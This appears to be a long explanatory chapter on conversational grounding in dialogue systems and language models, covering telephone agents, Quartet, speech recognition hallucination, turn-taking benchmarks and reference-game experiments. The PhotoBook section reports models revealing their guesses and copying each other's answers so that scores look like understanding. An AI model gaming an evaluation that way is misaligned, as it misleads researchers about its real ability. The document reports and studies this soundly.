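Engineers who build a dialogue system can read its state from its own records instead of inferring it from behaviour, but first they must define each state in terms a program can use. Several groups tried this in the 1990s, starting from Clark and Schaefer's list.

### A telephone agent that reports how far it got

In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan (1998) describes a man called Don, who wants to copy two files into a directory named "public". He types a command for each file, and each time the computer shows only a prompt. Don has forgotten to create the directory, so the computer copies the first file into a new file called "public", then overwrites it with the second. Both commands are legal, so the computer has no error to report. Only Don could notice the mistake, but the prompt gives him no sign of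 it.

Speech gives a dialogue system more ways to fail. When a caller finishes speaking and hears nothing, the system may have missed the words, may have failed to interpret them, or may still be carrying out the request. Callers then repeat themselves, shout, or pronounce everything carefully. Careful pronunciation can make things worse because it differs from the speech in the system's training data.

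In 1995, Brennan and Eric Hulteen published a design for a telephone agent that tells callers how far it has got with a request. They needed more than four states because an agent that acts for somebody can still fail after interpreting the request. The sample messages below are for a caller who wants to hear her email.

| State | What the system has done | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not attending | It can't receive input | None |
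| 1. Attending | It can receive input but has received none yet | "I'm listening." |
| 2. Receiving | It is receiving input but hasn't recognized it as well formed | "I heard something." |
| 3. Recognizing | It has recognized the input as well formed but has no interpretation | "I heard you say Read email messages." |
| 4. Interpreting | It has an interpretation but hasn't matched it to a command | "Do you want me to Read email messages?" |
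| 5. Intending | It has matched the input to a command but hasn't acted | "OK, I'll Read email messages." |
| 6. Acting | It is trying to carry out the command | It reads the messages aloud |
| 7. Reporting | It has tried, and gives the result | "That's all." |

An agent that sent every message would be tedious, so the design includes rules for choosing which to send. If processing fails, the agent reports the first state it couldn't complete. If a command is risky, it asks for confirmation before it acts. If it has recently failed at some state, it reports success at that state until it has been succeeding there for a while. Otherwise it does the task, and the caller can tell from a reply such as "You have five new email messages" that the earlier states succeeded. Brennan and Janet Cahn later proposed that callers should have their own signals, such as "huh?" and "no, I meant".

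Brennan writes that the first three of these states follow Clark and Schaefer's and that the next two divide their State 3, but the definitions suggest a different match. A system that can say only "I heard something" is like a listener in Clark and Schaefer's State 1, and Recognizing is closer to their State 2.

A more important difference is that Clark and Schaefer's listener must hear the words *correctly* to be in State 2, while the telephone agent can reach any of its states without being right. In one of Brennan's examples, the caller says "Read email messages" and the system answers "I heard you say Delete email messages". The system has reached Recognizing, but Clark and Schaefer would put it in State 1 for the word "read".

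### Traum's grounding acts

The contribution model is better at describing a finished conversation than at guiding a program during one, as Traum argues in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*. Suppose someone tells a rail freight planning program, "Move the boxcar to Corning", then adds, "and load it with oranges", and the program says "ok". On Clark and Schaefer's analysis, the two instructions are a single presentation. If the program had also said "ok" after the first instruction, they would have been two presentations. So when the program has heard only the first instruction and must decide whether to reply, it can't use the model to determine whether the presentation is over.

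Traum also objects that it is unclear when a contribution is complete if every acceptance needs its own acceptance, and that a relevant next turn can come from someone who missed the previous one. Traum suggests asking whether the turn would have made sense without the previous one. A short answer such as "about a hundred miles" would not, so it is strong evidence that the listener took in the question. In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, Traum concedes that Clark and Schaefer never meant their model as a design for software.

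Traum replaces the two phases with grounding acts, each of which a person can perform in one utterance. A speaker can initiate a unit of content, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, ask for a repair, ask for an acknowledgement, or cancel it. After each act, the program looks up the unit's new condition in a table, which also shows who has to do what next.

In the conversation about Norman's time off work, A's question initiates a unit, which then needs an acknowledgement from B. B's "pardon" asks for a repair, so the unit now needs a repair from A and then an acknowledgement from B. After A repeats the question, the unit needs only the acknowledgement. When B says "oh", the program marks the unit as grounded. The program never has to wait for a later turn to determine a unit's current state, though it can reopen the unit if somebody repairs it afterwards. In the boxcar case, it records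 one unit or two, depending on when the "ok" comes.

Traum and colleagues used the model in a working planning agent in the mid-1990s. To make it run, Traum had to reduce Clark and Schaefer's five types of evidence to a single act, acknowledging, and treat each unit as either grounded or not. Traum also stipulated that acknowledgements need no acknowledgement themselves, which prevents an infinite regress.

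The program also has to recognize which act a speaker has performed, and repetition makes this hard. The person who said "Forty-one" to the man who lived at forty-nine Skipton Place may have meant it as an acknowledgement, but it worked as a request for repair. Traum suggests that such a repetition may be both at once, an acknowledgement if it is right and a request for repair if it is wrong.

The table was designed for speech, and it fits other media less well. In one set of spoken planning dialogues, over 93 per cent of substantive turns drew some response that helped to ground them. When people solved a mystery by typing and sharing an electronic whiteboard, the figure was 41 per cent. To allow for such differences, Traum gives a rough formula for how useful an act would be:

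U = GC × (G₁ − G₀) / C

GC is how important it is to ground the content, G₀ is how well grounded it is already, G₁ is how well grounded it would be after the act, and C is how much effort the act takes. The formula explains why people leave much of what is written on a whiteboard unacknowledged, since everyone can see it. But a program needs a value for G₀ to use the formula, and it can never be certain how well the other person has understood it or how well it has understood them.

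### Quartet: choosing a reply under uncertainty

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, a paper by Tim Paek and Eric Horvitz from about 2000 that went online in 2013, describes a dialogue system called Quartet. The system has four levels adapted from Clark's levels: the channel (is the user attending to the system?), the signal (what were the words?), the intention (what does the user want?) and the conversation (are the two engaged in a joint activity?). Quartet estimates the probability of five outcomes: failure at one of the four levels, or no failure.

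The estimates came from Bayesian networks, which link variables by probabilities so that a program can work out how likely something is when it can't observe it directly. A camera was used to estimate whether the user was facing the system, and a speech recognizer and a parser supplied evidence about the words. Quartet then averaged how good each reply's possible results would be, weighted by how likely they were, and gave the reply with the highest average, called its expected utility.

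Suppose a visitor speaks to a computer receptionist, which guesses that he wants a shuttle. To keep the calculation short, this example uses invented numbers and assumes that he is talking to the receptionist and that only three cases are possible. There is a 60 per cent chance that the guess is right, a 25 per cent chance that the system misheard him, and a 15 per cent chance that it got the words right but mistook what he wanted. The middle columns give the utility of each reply in each case.

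| Reply | Guess is right (60%) | Misheard (25%) | Mistook the request (15%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the shuttle | 10 | −20 | −20 | −2.0 |
| "Can you repeat that?" | 4 | 7 | 0 | 4.15 |
| "You want a shuttle, right?" | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6.1 |

The last reply scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 = 6.1, so the receptionist should ask for confirmation. If the lobby is noisy and the chances are 20, 70 and 10 per cent, asking him to repeat himself scores 5.7, asking for confirmation 4.8, and calling the shuttle −14. In a quiet lobby, with chances of 95, 3 and 2 per cent, calling the shuttle scores highest, at 8.5.

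The method also turns the grounding criterion into a number. If the two kinds of failure occur in the same proportion as in the first example, the receptionist should act without asking once it is about 89 per cent sure. If sending an unwanted shuttle had a utility of 0 instead of −20, about 61 per cent would be enough. A designer who fixes the utilities in advance specifies how much evidence the purpose requires, which Clark's theory leaves open.

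Paek and Horvitz built two prototypes, a receptionist and a program called Presenter that changes PowerPoint slides. A visitor told the receptionist, "Hi, I'm here to visit Fred Smith. Can you contact him?" The recognizer produced "I am here to visit Fred Smith way you contact in". The visitor's likely purpose was still clear, so the receptionist offered to call Fred Smith. A longer request about a friend on the third floor came out so garbled that the receptionist replied, "I'm sorry, I may not have heard you properly". This reply tells the user that the system had trouble hearing him, so he knows to speak more clearly rather than explain more.

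Presenter has to ignore most of the speech it picks up, because the speaker is usually lecturing to an audience. If the words are clear but don't resemble a command, and the speaker isn't facing the camera, doing nothing has the highest expected utility. Presenter can also change its approach when a user keeps rejecting its guesses. In one example, it asks for confirmation each time at first, but after the third turn it does better to stop and look for the cause of the problem.

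The paper gives examples of this kind but no error counts, so it shows that the method can work but not how often. The first networks were also built by hand from factors in the psychological literature. If a network gives a wrong guess a high probability, Quartet acts on it immediately.

A camera can help a system judge a listener's understanding as well as attention. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Dialogue* (2022) describes a study by Yukiko Nakano and colleagues in which students gave each other directions with a map between them. When a listener kept looking at the speaker after a statement, the speaker's next remark explained it further 73 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent when the listener kept looking at the map. Speakers apparently took a steady gaze as a sign of trouble understanding, although Clark and Schaefer count continued attention as evidence of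 understanding. Nakano's group built the pattern into an information kiosk called MACK, and in a preliminary test people's glances at it resembled those between people.

### Is anyone talking to the machine?

Speech systems built since Quartet still need to detect when someone is addressing them, a task engineers call device-directed speech detection. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) cites an earlier detector for voice-controlled devices with an equal error rate of 5.2 per cent. When set so that its two error rates are equal, the detector accepts 5.2 per cent of the speech meant for others and rejects 5.2 per cent of the speech meant for it.

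Models that listen while they speak face the problem constantly. Dong and colleagues played them a user's request interrupted by an unrelated remark, which either came from a bystander or was made by the user to somebody else. The four commercial models stayed silent through the remark in 68.5 to 98.5 per cent of cases. When they did, only 74 to 81 per cent of their subsequent answers passed a check for ignoring the remark.

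Silence is weak evidence that a model recognized whom a remark was for. Voila-Autonomous, an open model, stayed silent in 99 per cent of the cases where the remark was not addressed to it, but it began an answer on time in only 44 per cent of the cases that called for one. A fair test has to include both kinds of case, with a separate score for each.

In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 2,000 synthetic conversations between three or four people and an assistant called Aria. The best of the eight open models, MiniCPM-o 4.5, spoke after 95.5 per cent of the requests that named Aria and after only 4 per cent of requests to other people or devices. PersonaPlex spoke after 99 per cent of the requests to Aria, but it kept quiet in only 4 per cent of the periods when it should have. MiniCPM-o was much better at recognizing requests than at dealing with them, and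 answered correctly in just 45 per cent of the cases where it responded.

### Transcribing the words correctly

Researchers usually measure how well a system hears by its word error rate. To calculate it, they compare the system's transcript with a correct one, count the words the system replaced, left out or inserted, and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript.

Speech recognition error rates on clear recordings are now very low. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives gains over its strongest competitor that imply an error rate of about 1.2 per cent on the easier half of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and 2.2 per cent on the harder half. The figure is about 4.2 per cent on the English part of FLEURS, another collection. Accents, strong emotion, background noise and casual conversation make recognition harder. Most benchmarks rarely include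 these conditions, so *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tests 40 systems on them.

A low error rate means that a system usually gets the words right, but it doesn't show which mistakes matter. When a user told Presenter "Next slide please", the recognizer produced "Next slide Luiz". One word in three was wrong, but Presenter still moved to the next slide. A system that mishears "Read email messages" as "Delete email messages" also gets one word in three wrong, but the caller could lose her messages. Strictly, both systems fell short of State 2, though Presenter did what the user wanted, like the dinner guest who caught only the word "salt".

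### Words that nobody said

Some recognizers also produce fluent sentences when nobody has spoken. The best-studied case is Whisper, a widely used recognizer from OpenAI. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that its large-v3 version produced text for 87 per cent of their recordings without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test of the same version that found 40 per cent. The gap shows how much the result depends on the recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that two newer recognizers, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, each produced text for about 25 per cent of files that contained only noise.

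Real speech produces fewer invented phrases, but they don't affect all speakers equally. In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). The rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

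Clark and Schaefer's states don't cover this failure. They describe how much of an utterance the listener took in, but here the machine has words even though there was no utterance. The telephone agent's states do cover it, but unhelpfully, because any well-formed sentence counts as Recognizing, wherever it came from. If the recognizer then passes its transcript to a language model, the invented sentence looks exactly like one the user spoke.

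Aparin and colleagues found that the internal activity of Whisper, a speech recognizer, differs between recordings that lead it to invent text and recordings that don't, so the recognizer itself may contain the information needed to tell them apart. By adjusting that activity, they cut the rate of invented text from 87 to 27 per cent, with only a small loss of accuracy on speech.

### Saying "mhm" at the right moment

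Dong and colleagues found that commercial voice models rarely acknowledge a user who is still talking, but engineers can make a model do this much more often. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) added a small component that reads a model's internal activity and predicts when a person would say something like "uh-huh". When the probability passes a threshold, the component makes the model say it. Human raters judged the results on a par with real acknowledgements.

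Traum treats a person's "uh-huh" as a claim of understanding, which is trustworthy if the person is knowledgeable and honest. The component that triggers the model's acknowledgements predicts when to speak, not whether the model has understood, so an "uh-huh" from it shows only that an acknowledgement was likely at that moment. An engineer can get more acknowledgements by lowering the component's threshold.

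The acknowledgement and the answer may even come from different models. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 can delegate deeper reasoning to other models while it handles the conversation. When it does, an "mhm" gives the user evidence about the model that is talking but hardly any about the model that will work out the answer.

Timing in general is difficult to measure. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems with the same recorded users. One part requires a system to make a short acknowledgement during a long turn without taking over. In another, the user pauses for a second and a half mid-sentence, and any sound from the system, even an "mhm", counts as a failure. GPT-Live passed 86 per cent of the timing tests as a user would hear it, but 56 per cent after He and colleagues removed a network delay of about 1.5 seconds. The delay had apparently shifted some of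 its speech out of moments when it should have been quiet.

People manage this partly by anticipating. He and colleagues cite a finding from *TurnBench* (2026) that human speakers typically start about 150 milliseconds before the other person finishes. The best of the 14 systems in that benchmark detected 84.5 per cent of turn endings, typically 368 milliseconds late. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) scored timing so that the right delay depends on what the speaker intends. The best of 11 systems scored 0.47, compared with 0.86 for people.

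The systems with the best timing don't always give the best answers. Of the seven systems He and colleagues tested, one used an older design that transcribes a turn, sends the text to a language model, and reads out the reply. It had the second-worst timing but the best score on spoken tasks, 38 out of 50. He and colleagues also asked questions that only the earlier conversation could settle, such as which shop to go to when the user had never named one. Commercial systems passed 67 to 88 per cent of these checks, and open models that listen while speaking passed 14 to 35 per cent. These checks measure what a system took from the conversation much better than a count of its acknowledgements would.

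In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) tested what prompts models to speak. They played monologues to five families of models and changed only one remark in each. The models spoke far more reliably when the remark addressed them, or when the talking stopped, than when the remark contained a false fact or described a danger, even though a person who understood that somebody was about to get hurt would interrupt.

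### Noticing and hearing typed words

In a typed conversation with one user, the model gets past the lower states almost automatically. The software runs the model whenever the user presses send, so the user doesn't have to get its attention. State 0 happens only if the message never arrives or the software cuts it from a conversation that has grown too long. Otherwise, the model receives the same characters that the user typed.

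This was less true of older programs. Brennan lists misspellings, unknown words and stray keystrokes as reasons why a typed command might get no further than Receiving. In one of her examples, a library database displays "PLEASE SELECT COMMAND MODE". A student types "Please find an author named Octavia Butler", and the database rejects "please" as an invalid command. Present-day language models handle such input easily. A typing slip can still cause trouble when it produces another real word, such as "now" for "not". The model then receives exactly what the user typed, but not the word the user meant. This could be called a failure of either hearing or understanding.

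Noticing becomes a task again when several people share a chat. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro transcripts of their conversations, with each speaker labelled. It responded to 94.7 per cent of the requests that named Aria, but to only 30.4 per cent of those where the context alone showed that the request was for Aria. It had every word in both cases, so it was failing to infer whom the speaker meant. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested three smaller models on 880 turns with a clear addressee. Two judged about 99 per cent correctly. The third answered 62 per cent of the turns meant for somebody else, including one that began "Fair enough, Robin".

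For a chatbot with a single user, then, almost every misunderstanding will leave it in State 2.

### What a working system can settle

The designers of these systems defined each state by what puts the system into it and what the system does next, which philosophers call a functional definition. The telephone agent is Interpreting when it has an interpretation and must now look for a command. A machine can keep track of such states and use them sensibly. When the receptionist asks a visitor to repeat himself because the words were unclear, it does part of what Barbara did when she asked "have a car?"

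State 3 depends on what the speaker meant, so it isn't defined in this way. The agent that reported "Delete email messages" had an accurate record of its own progress but was wrong about what the caller meant. A system's report of its own state therefore can't prove that it has understood. People also have only their own judgment to go on, and they are sometimes sure of a wrong interpretation.

Brennan writes of "shared context" between a user and a computer and keeps "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware of what they share. Traum saw computer systems as a good place to test theories of grounding, because researchers can examine their internal representations as well as their behaviour. He also asked whether a system needs an explicit model of grounding to behave properly. Many newer speech models learn from recorded dialogue when to speak, with no table of grounding states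 like Traum's. The work on Whisper and on acknowledgements suggests that such models contain some of the relevant information, though nobody deliberately put it there.

How much a functional definition of understanding leaves out also depends on the task. Presenter has only a few commands. If it reliably moves forward on "Next slide please" and stays on the current slide when the speaker is only talking about slides, it is hard to say what else it would need to understand. The definition leaves out more when Ann says "She's leaving", because no list of commands contains what she means.

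## Experiments in which language models must agree on what words refer to

Researchers have also given the matching task to language models. A model that accepts pictures can be the director or the matcher, with a person or another model as its partner.

### Twelve baskets

Susan Brennan, Clark's co-author on the 1991 chapter, helped run one of the most thorough of these experiments, reported in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026). It tested every combination of a person and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as director and matcher. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which can take in pictures.

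The director saw 12 baskets in a certain order and described them one at a time in a text chat. The matcher saw the same baskets mixed with a few others, and had to put them in the director's order. Both could type as much as they liked. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each time, and saw their score after every round. Few baskets have their own names, so the partners had to find something to call them, such as "scary rodent", which one human pair settled on.

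People knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which. The final data came from 89 pairs. The table shows each kind of pair's initial accuracy and the average change in accuracy per round. Changes in brackets could easily be due to chance.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy, change per round | Total words, change per round | Turns, change per round | Words describing baskets, change per round |
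|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 | −4.1 | −37 |
| Model and model | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | (+11) | (−0.3) | (−2) |
| Model directing a person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | (−25) | (+0.2) | −37 |
| Person directing a model | 22 | Lowest of the four | (−1.1 points) | (−129) | −5.7 | −32 |

Human pairs placed over 90 per cent of the baskets correctly by the fourth round, while writing less and less. The accuracy of model pairs fell from 92 to 77 per cent. The model pairs wrote about 1,400 words in every round, roughly three times what human pairs wrote in their first round.

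Human pairs and model pairs both reused their wording. In human pairs, more than half of the content words in a description came from the previous round's description of the same basket, and in model pairs about 60 per cent did. But the human descriptions got shorter, like the one that became "the ice skater", while one model director still described a picnic basket's shape, lid and strap as thoroughly in the fourth round as in the first.

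Pairs in which a person directed the model wrote more and took more turns than any other kind of pair. One director adopted the model's wording and began to mention a rabbit basket's feet in response to the model's repeated questions about them. When the model directed a person, its descriptions had less and less in common with its earlier ones, and some people who had asked for clarification gave up.

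As matcher, GPT-5.2 usually repeated the description back and often asked the director to confirm it, where a person would type "done" or "got it". Repetition is the strongest evidence of understanding on Clark and Schaefer's list. Yet the model sometimes placed the wrong basket even after the director had answered its question. The experiment can reveal this mismatch because it tests understanding through the matcher's choices and evidence of understanding through the chat.

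The study tests shared belief only from the human side. In a survey afterwards, human directors rated the matcher's understanding at 4.53 out of 5 when the matcher was a person and 2.55 when it was the model.

### Did GPT-5.2 build any common ground?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". That goes further than their results.

After the first round, the model, as director, sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong one, so some of the lost accuracy had little to do with how well the matcher understood. In one conversation, a person spent two rounds asking about the band on a bucket-shaped basket and placed it correctly both times. In the third round, the model should have described that basket again but described one shaped like a cat's head. The person put the cat's-head basket in the requested position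 and typed "done", but the pair lost the point. Losing track of which basket to describe is a serious fault in a director, but it is a different fault from being unable to agree on a name with a partner.

The instructions also worked against the model. Before each round, the software told it that the feedback from the previous round "shows DIFFERENT baskets", although they were the same baskets in a new order. A model that took this literally would have had little reason to reuse its earlier names for the baskets. The instructions also told the director to wait for confirmation before going on to the next basket, so Zeng and colleagues had asked for some of the checking they criticize.

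They tried a simpler prompt without the advice on how to communicate, and accuracy still fell from 100 to 75 per cent. But they don't list the sentence about different baskets among the parts they removed.

The biggest reservation is that Zeng and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning in the main runs to keep its replies quick. They then tried three levels of reasoning with pairs of models, but ran each level no more than twice.

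| Reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Words describing the baskets, round 1 to round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main runs) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% | 446 to 446 |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 422 to 355 |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 361 to 540 |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% | 663 to 327 |

Zeng and colleagues find no sign of common ground here because accuracy did not rise steadily, but these pairs had almost no room to improve, since 92 per cent means one basket wrong out of 12. They finished about as accurate as the human pairs. With high reasoning, the descriptions shrank by half, which is what researchers look for in people. With medium reasoning they grew by half, and one or two runs are too few to tell a trend from luck. All of these pairs still wrote more than 1,100 words in the last round, far more than people needed.

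The evidence against GPT-5.2 is stronger when its partner is not a copy of itself. Two copies of one model may interpret a description alike without working anything out together. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its partner, accuracy fell to 50 per cent by the fourth round, whichever model directed. When GPT-5.2 directed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy ended at 8 per cent. The results with human partners are also poor, but Zeng and colleagues tested those pairs only with reasoning off.

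Without reasoning and under these instructions, GPT-5.2 did not use its history with a partner to become more accurate or more concise. The model dates from late 2025, and the result may not hold for the stronger models released since.

### Pairs of models

A similar experiment gave nearly the opposite result for pairs of models. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners described ten tangrams to each other five times, swapping roles after every description. The model was GPT-5, an earlier version, with reasoning set to low. Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent accuracy, and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 started at 56 per cent, reached 86 per cent in the second round, and were at 99 per cent by the fourth.

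If two copies of GPT-5 succeeded only because they describe and interpret shapes alike, they should have succeeded from the beginning. They did poorly at first, so they must have learned something from the earlier turns, which is hard to reconcile with a complete inability to use a shared history. They did not save any effort, though, since their descriptions averaged 58 words at first and 56 at the end.

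The rules probably helped, because both partners learned after every description which figure the director had meant, whereas Zeng and colleagues' pairs got feedback only at the end of a round. Once a matcher knows which figure a description belongs to, it only has to recognize the wording when the director repeats it, as people can when they hear "the ice skater" for the fourth time.

However, the matcher in this game could not reply, so the software's feedback replaced the "yes" or "which one?" that a listener would say in a conversation. The design tests whether the matcher understands, but not whether it can show that it does.

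Reusing a partner's words is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two speakers describing the same shape will use some of the same words. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, checked for this by making artificial pairs. They combined one side of a pair's conversation about a figure with the other side of a different pair's conversation about the same figure, from about the same point in the game. Both speakers had described the figure before, but never to each other.

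In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained wording that both partners used, with odds nearly seven times higher than in the artificial pairs. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, 98 per cent of turns contained such wording in both real and artificial pairs. The models picked the right figure in 95 per cent of rounds, but they did not agree on names specific to their pair.

At 98 per cent, however, the measure was too close to its maximum to show an effect of shared history. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as the human ones, so almost any two would have shared a phrase. A second measure, of how much shared wording the partners used over time, did show a small difference between real and artificial pairs. The models also had less chance to settle on names, because a game ended whenever the director gave away the target's label. Each figure came up 1.7 times in an average game,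 compared with 3.9 times for people, although people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention.

The experiment is still valuable for its control, which compares real pairs with pairs that have no common history. A shared belief about what to call a figure has to rest on something that happened between the partners, so this comparison is the closest any of these designs comes to testing for such a belief. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that reasoning would have helped GPT-5.2, because GPT-5 made more mistakes as the game went on even with high reasoning.

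Results for other models are mixed. Bingham (2026, *TRACE*) describes an experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds of tangrams, but pairs of five other models formed no comparable conventions.

### Agreement by copying

Two models can also agree without either understanding the other. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) used a game called PhotoBook, in which each player has three photographs to ask about and must find out by chatting which ones their partner also has. Each model played 50 three-round games with a copy of itself. The figures for human players come from earlier recordings.

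| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 came close to the human score, but Imai and colleagues noticed that the models often revealed their answers in the chat and then copied each other's. Copying helps only when both players have the same correct answers, for example "shared, different, shared". In those rounds GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher, out of 6, than in rounds where the correct answers differed. For people the gap was less than a tenth of a point. Revising the prompt to forbid revealing guesses reduced GPT-4.1's gap to about a quarter of a point.

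PhotoBook should be a good test of understanding, since neither player can see the other's photographs. Both players must also commit to an answer, and their answers are useful evidence of what each took the other to mean. Copying spoils both the test and the evidence. If a player changes "different" to "shared" just because its partner said so, it looks as if a description persuaded it, and the final answers match whether or not it understood the description.

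The human pairs also kept their turns short, which lets a partner object early. They averaged fewer than five words a turn, while the two models with the longest conversations averaged over fifty.

### A person and a model

Jones and colleagues found that human pairs and GPT-5 pairs did well, but mixed pairs did badly, starting at 54 per cent and reaching only about 70. Part of the reason seems to be that people and the model describe things differently. In human pairs, 68 per cent of descriptions were comparisons like "the ice skater". In model pairs, only 5 per cent were, and the rest mostly listed triangles, angles and positions. When people in mixed pairs proposed a short name, the model would go back to describing geometry on its next turn.

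GPT-5 also failed to use evidence from the game that a human partner had understood it. When it described a figure to a person, the success of its previous description made no reliable difference to how likely the next one was to resemble it. In every other combination of director and matcher, a description was more likely to resemble the previous one if the previous one had worked.

A second experiment tested whether style was the whole problem. Jones and colleagues told the model to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and it reused successful descriptions more than unsuccessful ones. Accuracy in mixed pairs rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. With the same prompt, two copies of the model playing together were concise and highly accurate.

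Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. This would explain why two models succeed where a model and a person fail. Seeing the figures compatibly can't be strictly necessary, because the two students who called one tangram "your monk and my machine-gun" still placed it correctly. But those students could talk about their disagreement, unlike Jones and colleagues' players.

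The new prompt had a much larger effect on what people believed about their partner. Only 12 per cent of those who played with the ordinary version of GPT-5 thought it was human, compared with 59 per cent for the version told to write like a person. People also rated the second version as more helpful and more adaptable. A user's impression of being understood may therefore depend a good deal on style, and it can improve much faster than the model's actual understanding.

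### Models as overhearers

A model that reads other people's conversations can't ask questions, so experiments on overhearing test understanding alone. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the transcripts of ten human pairs who had matched pictures of dogs and baskets. Brennan and a colleague had recorded the conversations in 2001 but never published them, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Each model received the transcript of a round and the pictures, then tried to list the pictures in the director's order.

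The human matchers had made no mistakes. The three large commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 46 and 77 per cent correct depending on the round and the pictures, and the open models never scored above 43. Schober and Clark's human overhearers were right about 80 per cent of the time in their first round and 90 by their fourth, but they worked with different pictures, so the comparison is only rough.

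Wang and colleagues report that no model improved consistently as it read more of a pair's conversations. Zeng and colleagues later say the models showed no improvement, which overstates the finding. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash read all four rounds from the start, each gained about 2 to 3.5 points a round, for both dogs and baskets. They improved less reliably when they started at a later round.

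Long transcripts seem to have been part of the difficulty. When the models received all four rounds at once, they did worse from the second round on, by as much as 26 points for GPT-4o. When they received the conversation about one object at a time, Qwen2.5-VL-32B improved by more than 13 points on both sets of pictures, and GPT-4o improved by 16 points on the dog pictures. A model can evidently fail this task by losing track of which part of a conversation belongs to which picture, even if it could follow each part separately.

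Models do better when they have less to keep track of. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) showed models four photographs and gave them descriptions from recorded human games, one at a time, with the right answer after each. The human speakers' descriptions got shorter as the games went on. Over the same period, the accuracy of a version of GPT-4 fell from 87.5 to 83.8 per cent when it saw each description without the earlier ones, but rose from 88.9 to 91.2 per cent when it had the whole history. The differences are small, but they suggest that the earlier turns helped it to follow the shorter descriptions.

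GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached 100 per cent when the photographs appeared only once and kept the same labels throughout. But Hua and Artzi point out that a model could achieve this score by remembering that similar words had gone with picture B last time, without looking at the picture.

### Do models learn to say less?

Hua and Artzi also had five models do the describing. The partner then has to meet the three demands on a listener, so the experiment instead tests whether the model detects that the partner has understood and makes use of that.

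Without special instructions, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, and the two open models mostly repeated their first ones. Telling the models to give no more information than necessary made GPT-4 and Claude briefer, but they kept introducing new words and so never settled on names. Three of the models behaved like people only when Hua and Artzi told them both to shorten their messages and to build each one from words they had already used, which human partners normally work out between themselves.

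This doesn't clearly count against a model's understanding. On Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, people shorten their descriptions to save both partners effort. Models have no such reason to avoid writing sixty words, and their developers had mostly rewarded good answers, not short ones. A model could know that its partner would recognize "the ice skater" and still write a longer description.

If so, training should be able to change the behaviour. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) collected examples from television scripts in which a character mentions something at length and later refers to it more briefly. They trained two small open models to prefer the full version for the first mention and the brief version for later ones. The models then played a word game, not used in training, in which they had to describe everyday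 objects without naming them. Before the training, neither model had shortened its messages. Afterwards, Google's Gemma cut its messages from 42 characters to 31 over six rounds, and Meta's Llama from 48 to 42, while accuracy rose.

People shortened their descriptions to an average of 17 characters, but that average excludes the 35.5 per cent of human players who kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues think these players had misread the instructions, but the players still did what researchers criticize models for doing.

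Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained Gemma to shorten its messages without examples of people doing so. One copy of the model wrote four descriptions of the same picture, and another copy guessed the picture from each. The training then favoured the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over any that were longer or had failed. After many such games, the model played with human listeners. With photographs, its messages shrank by 41 per cent over a game while the listeners' success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, messages shrank by 29 per cent and success rose by 27 per cent. Listeners also chose faster than with models that had not learned to be brief.

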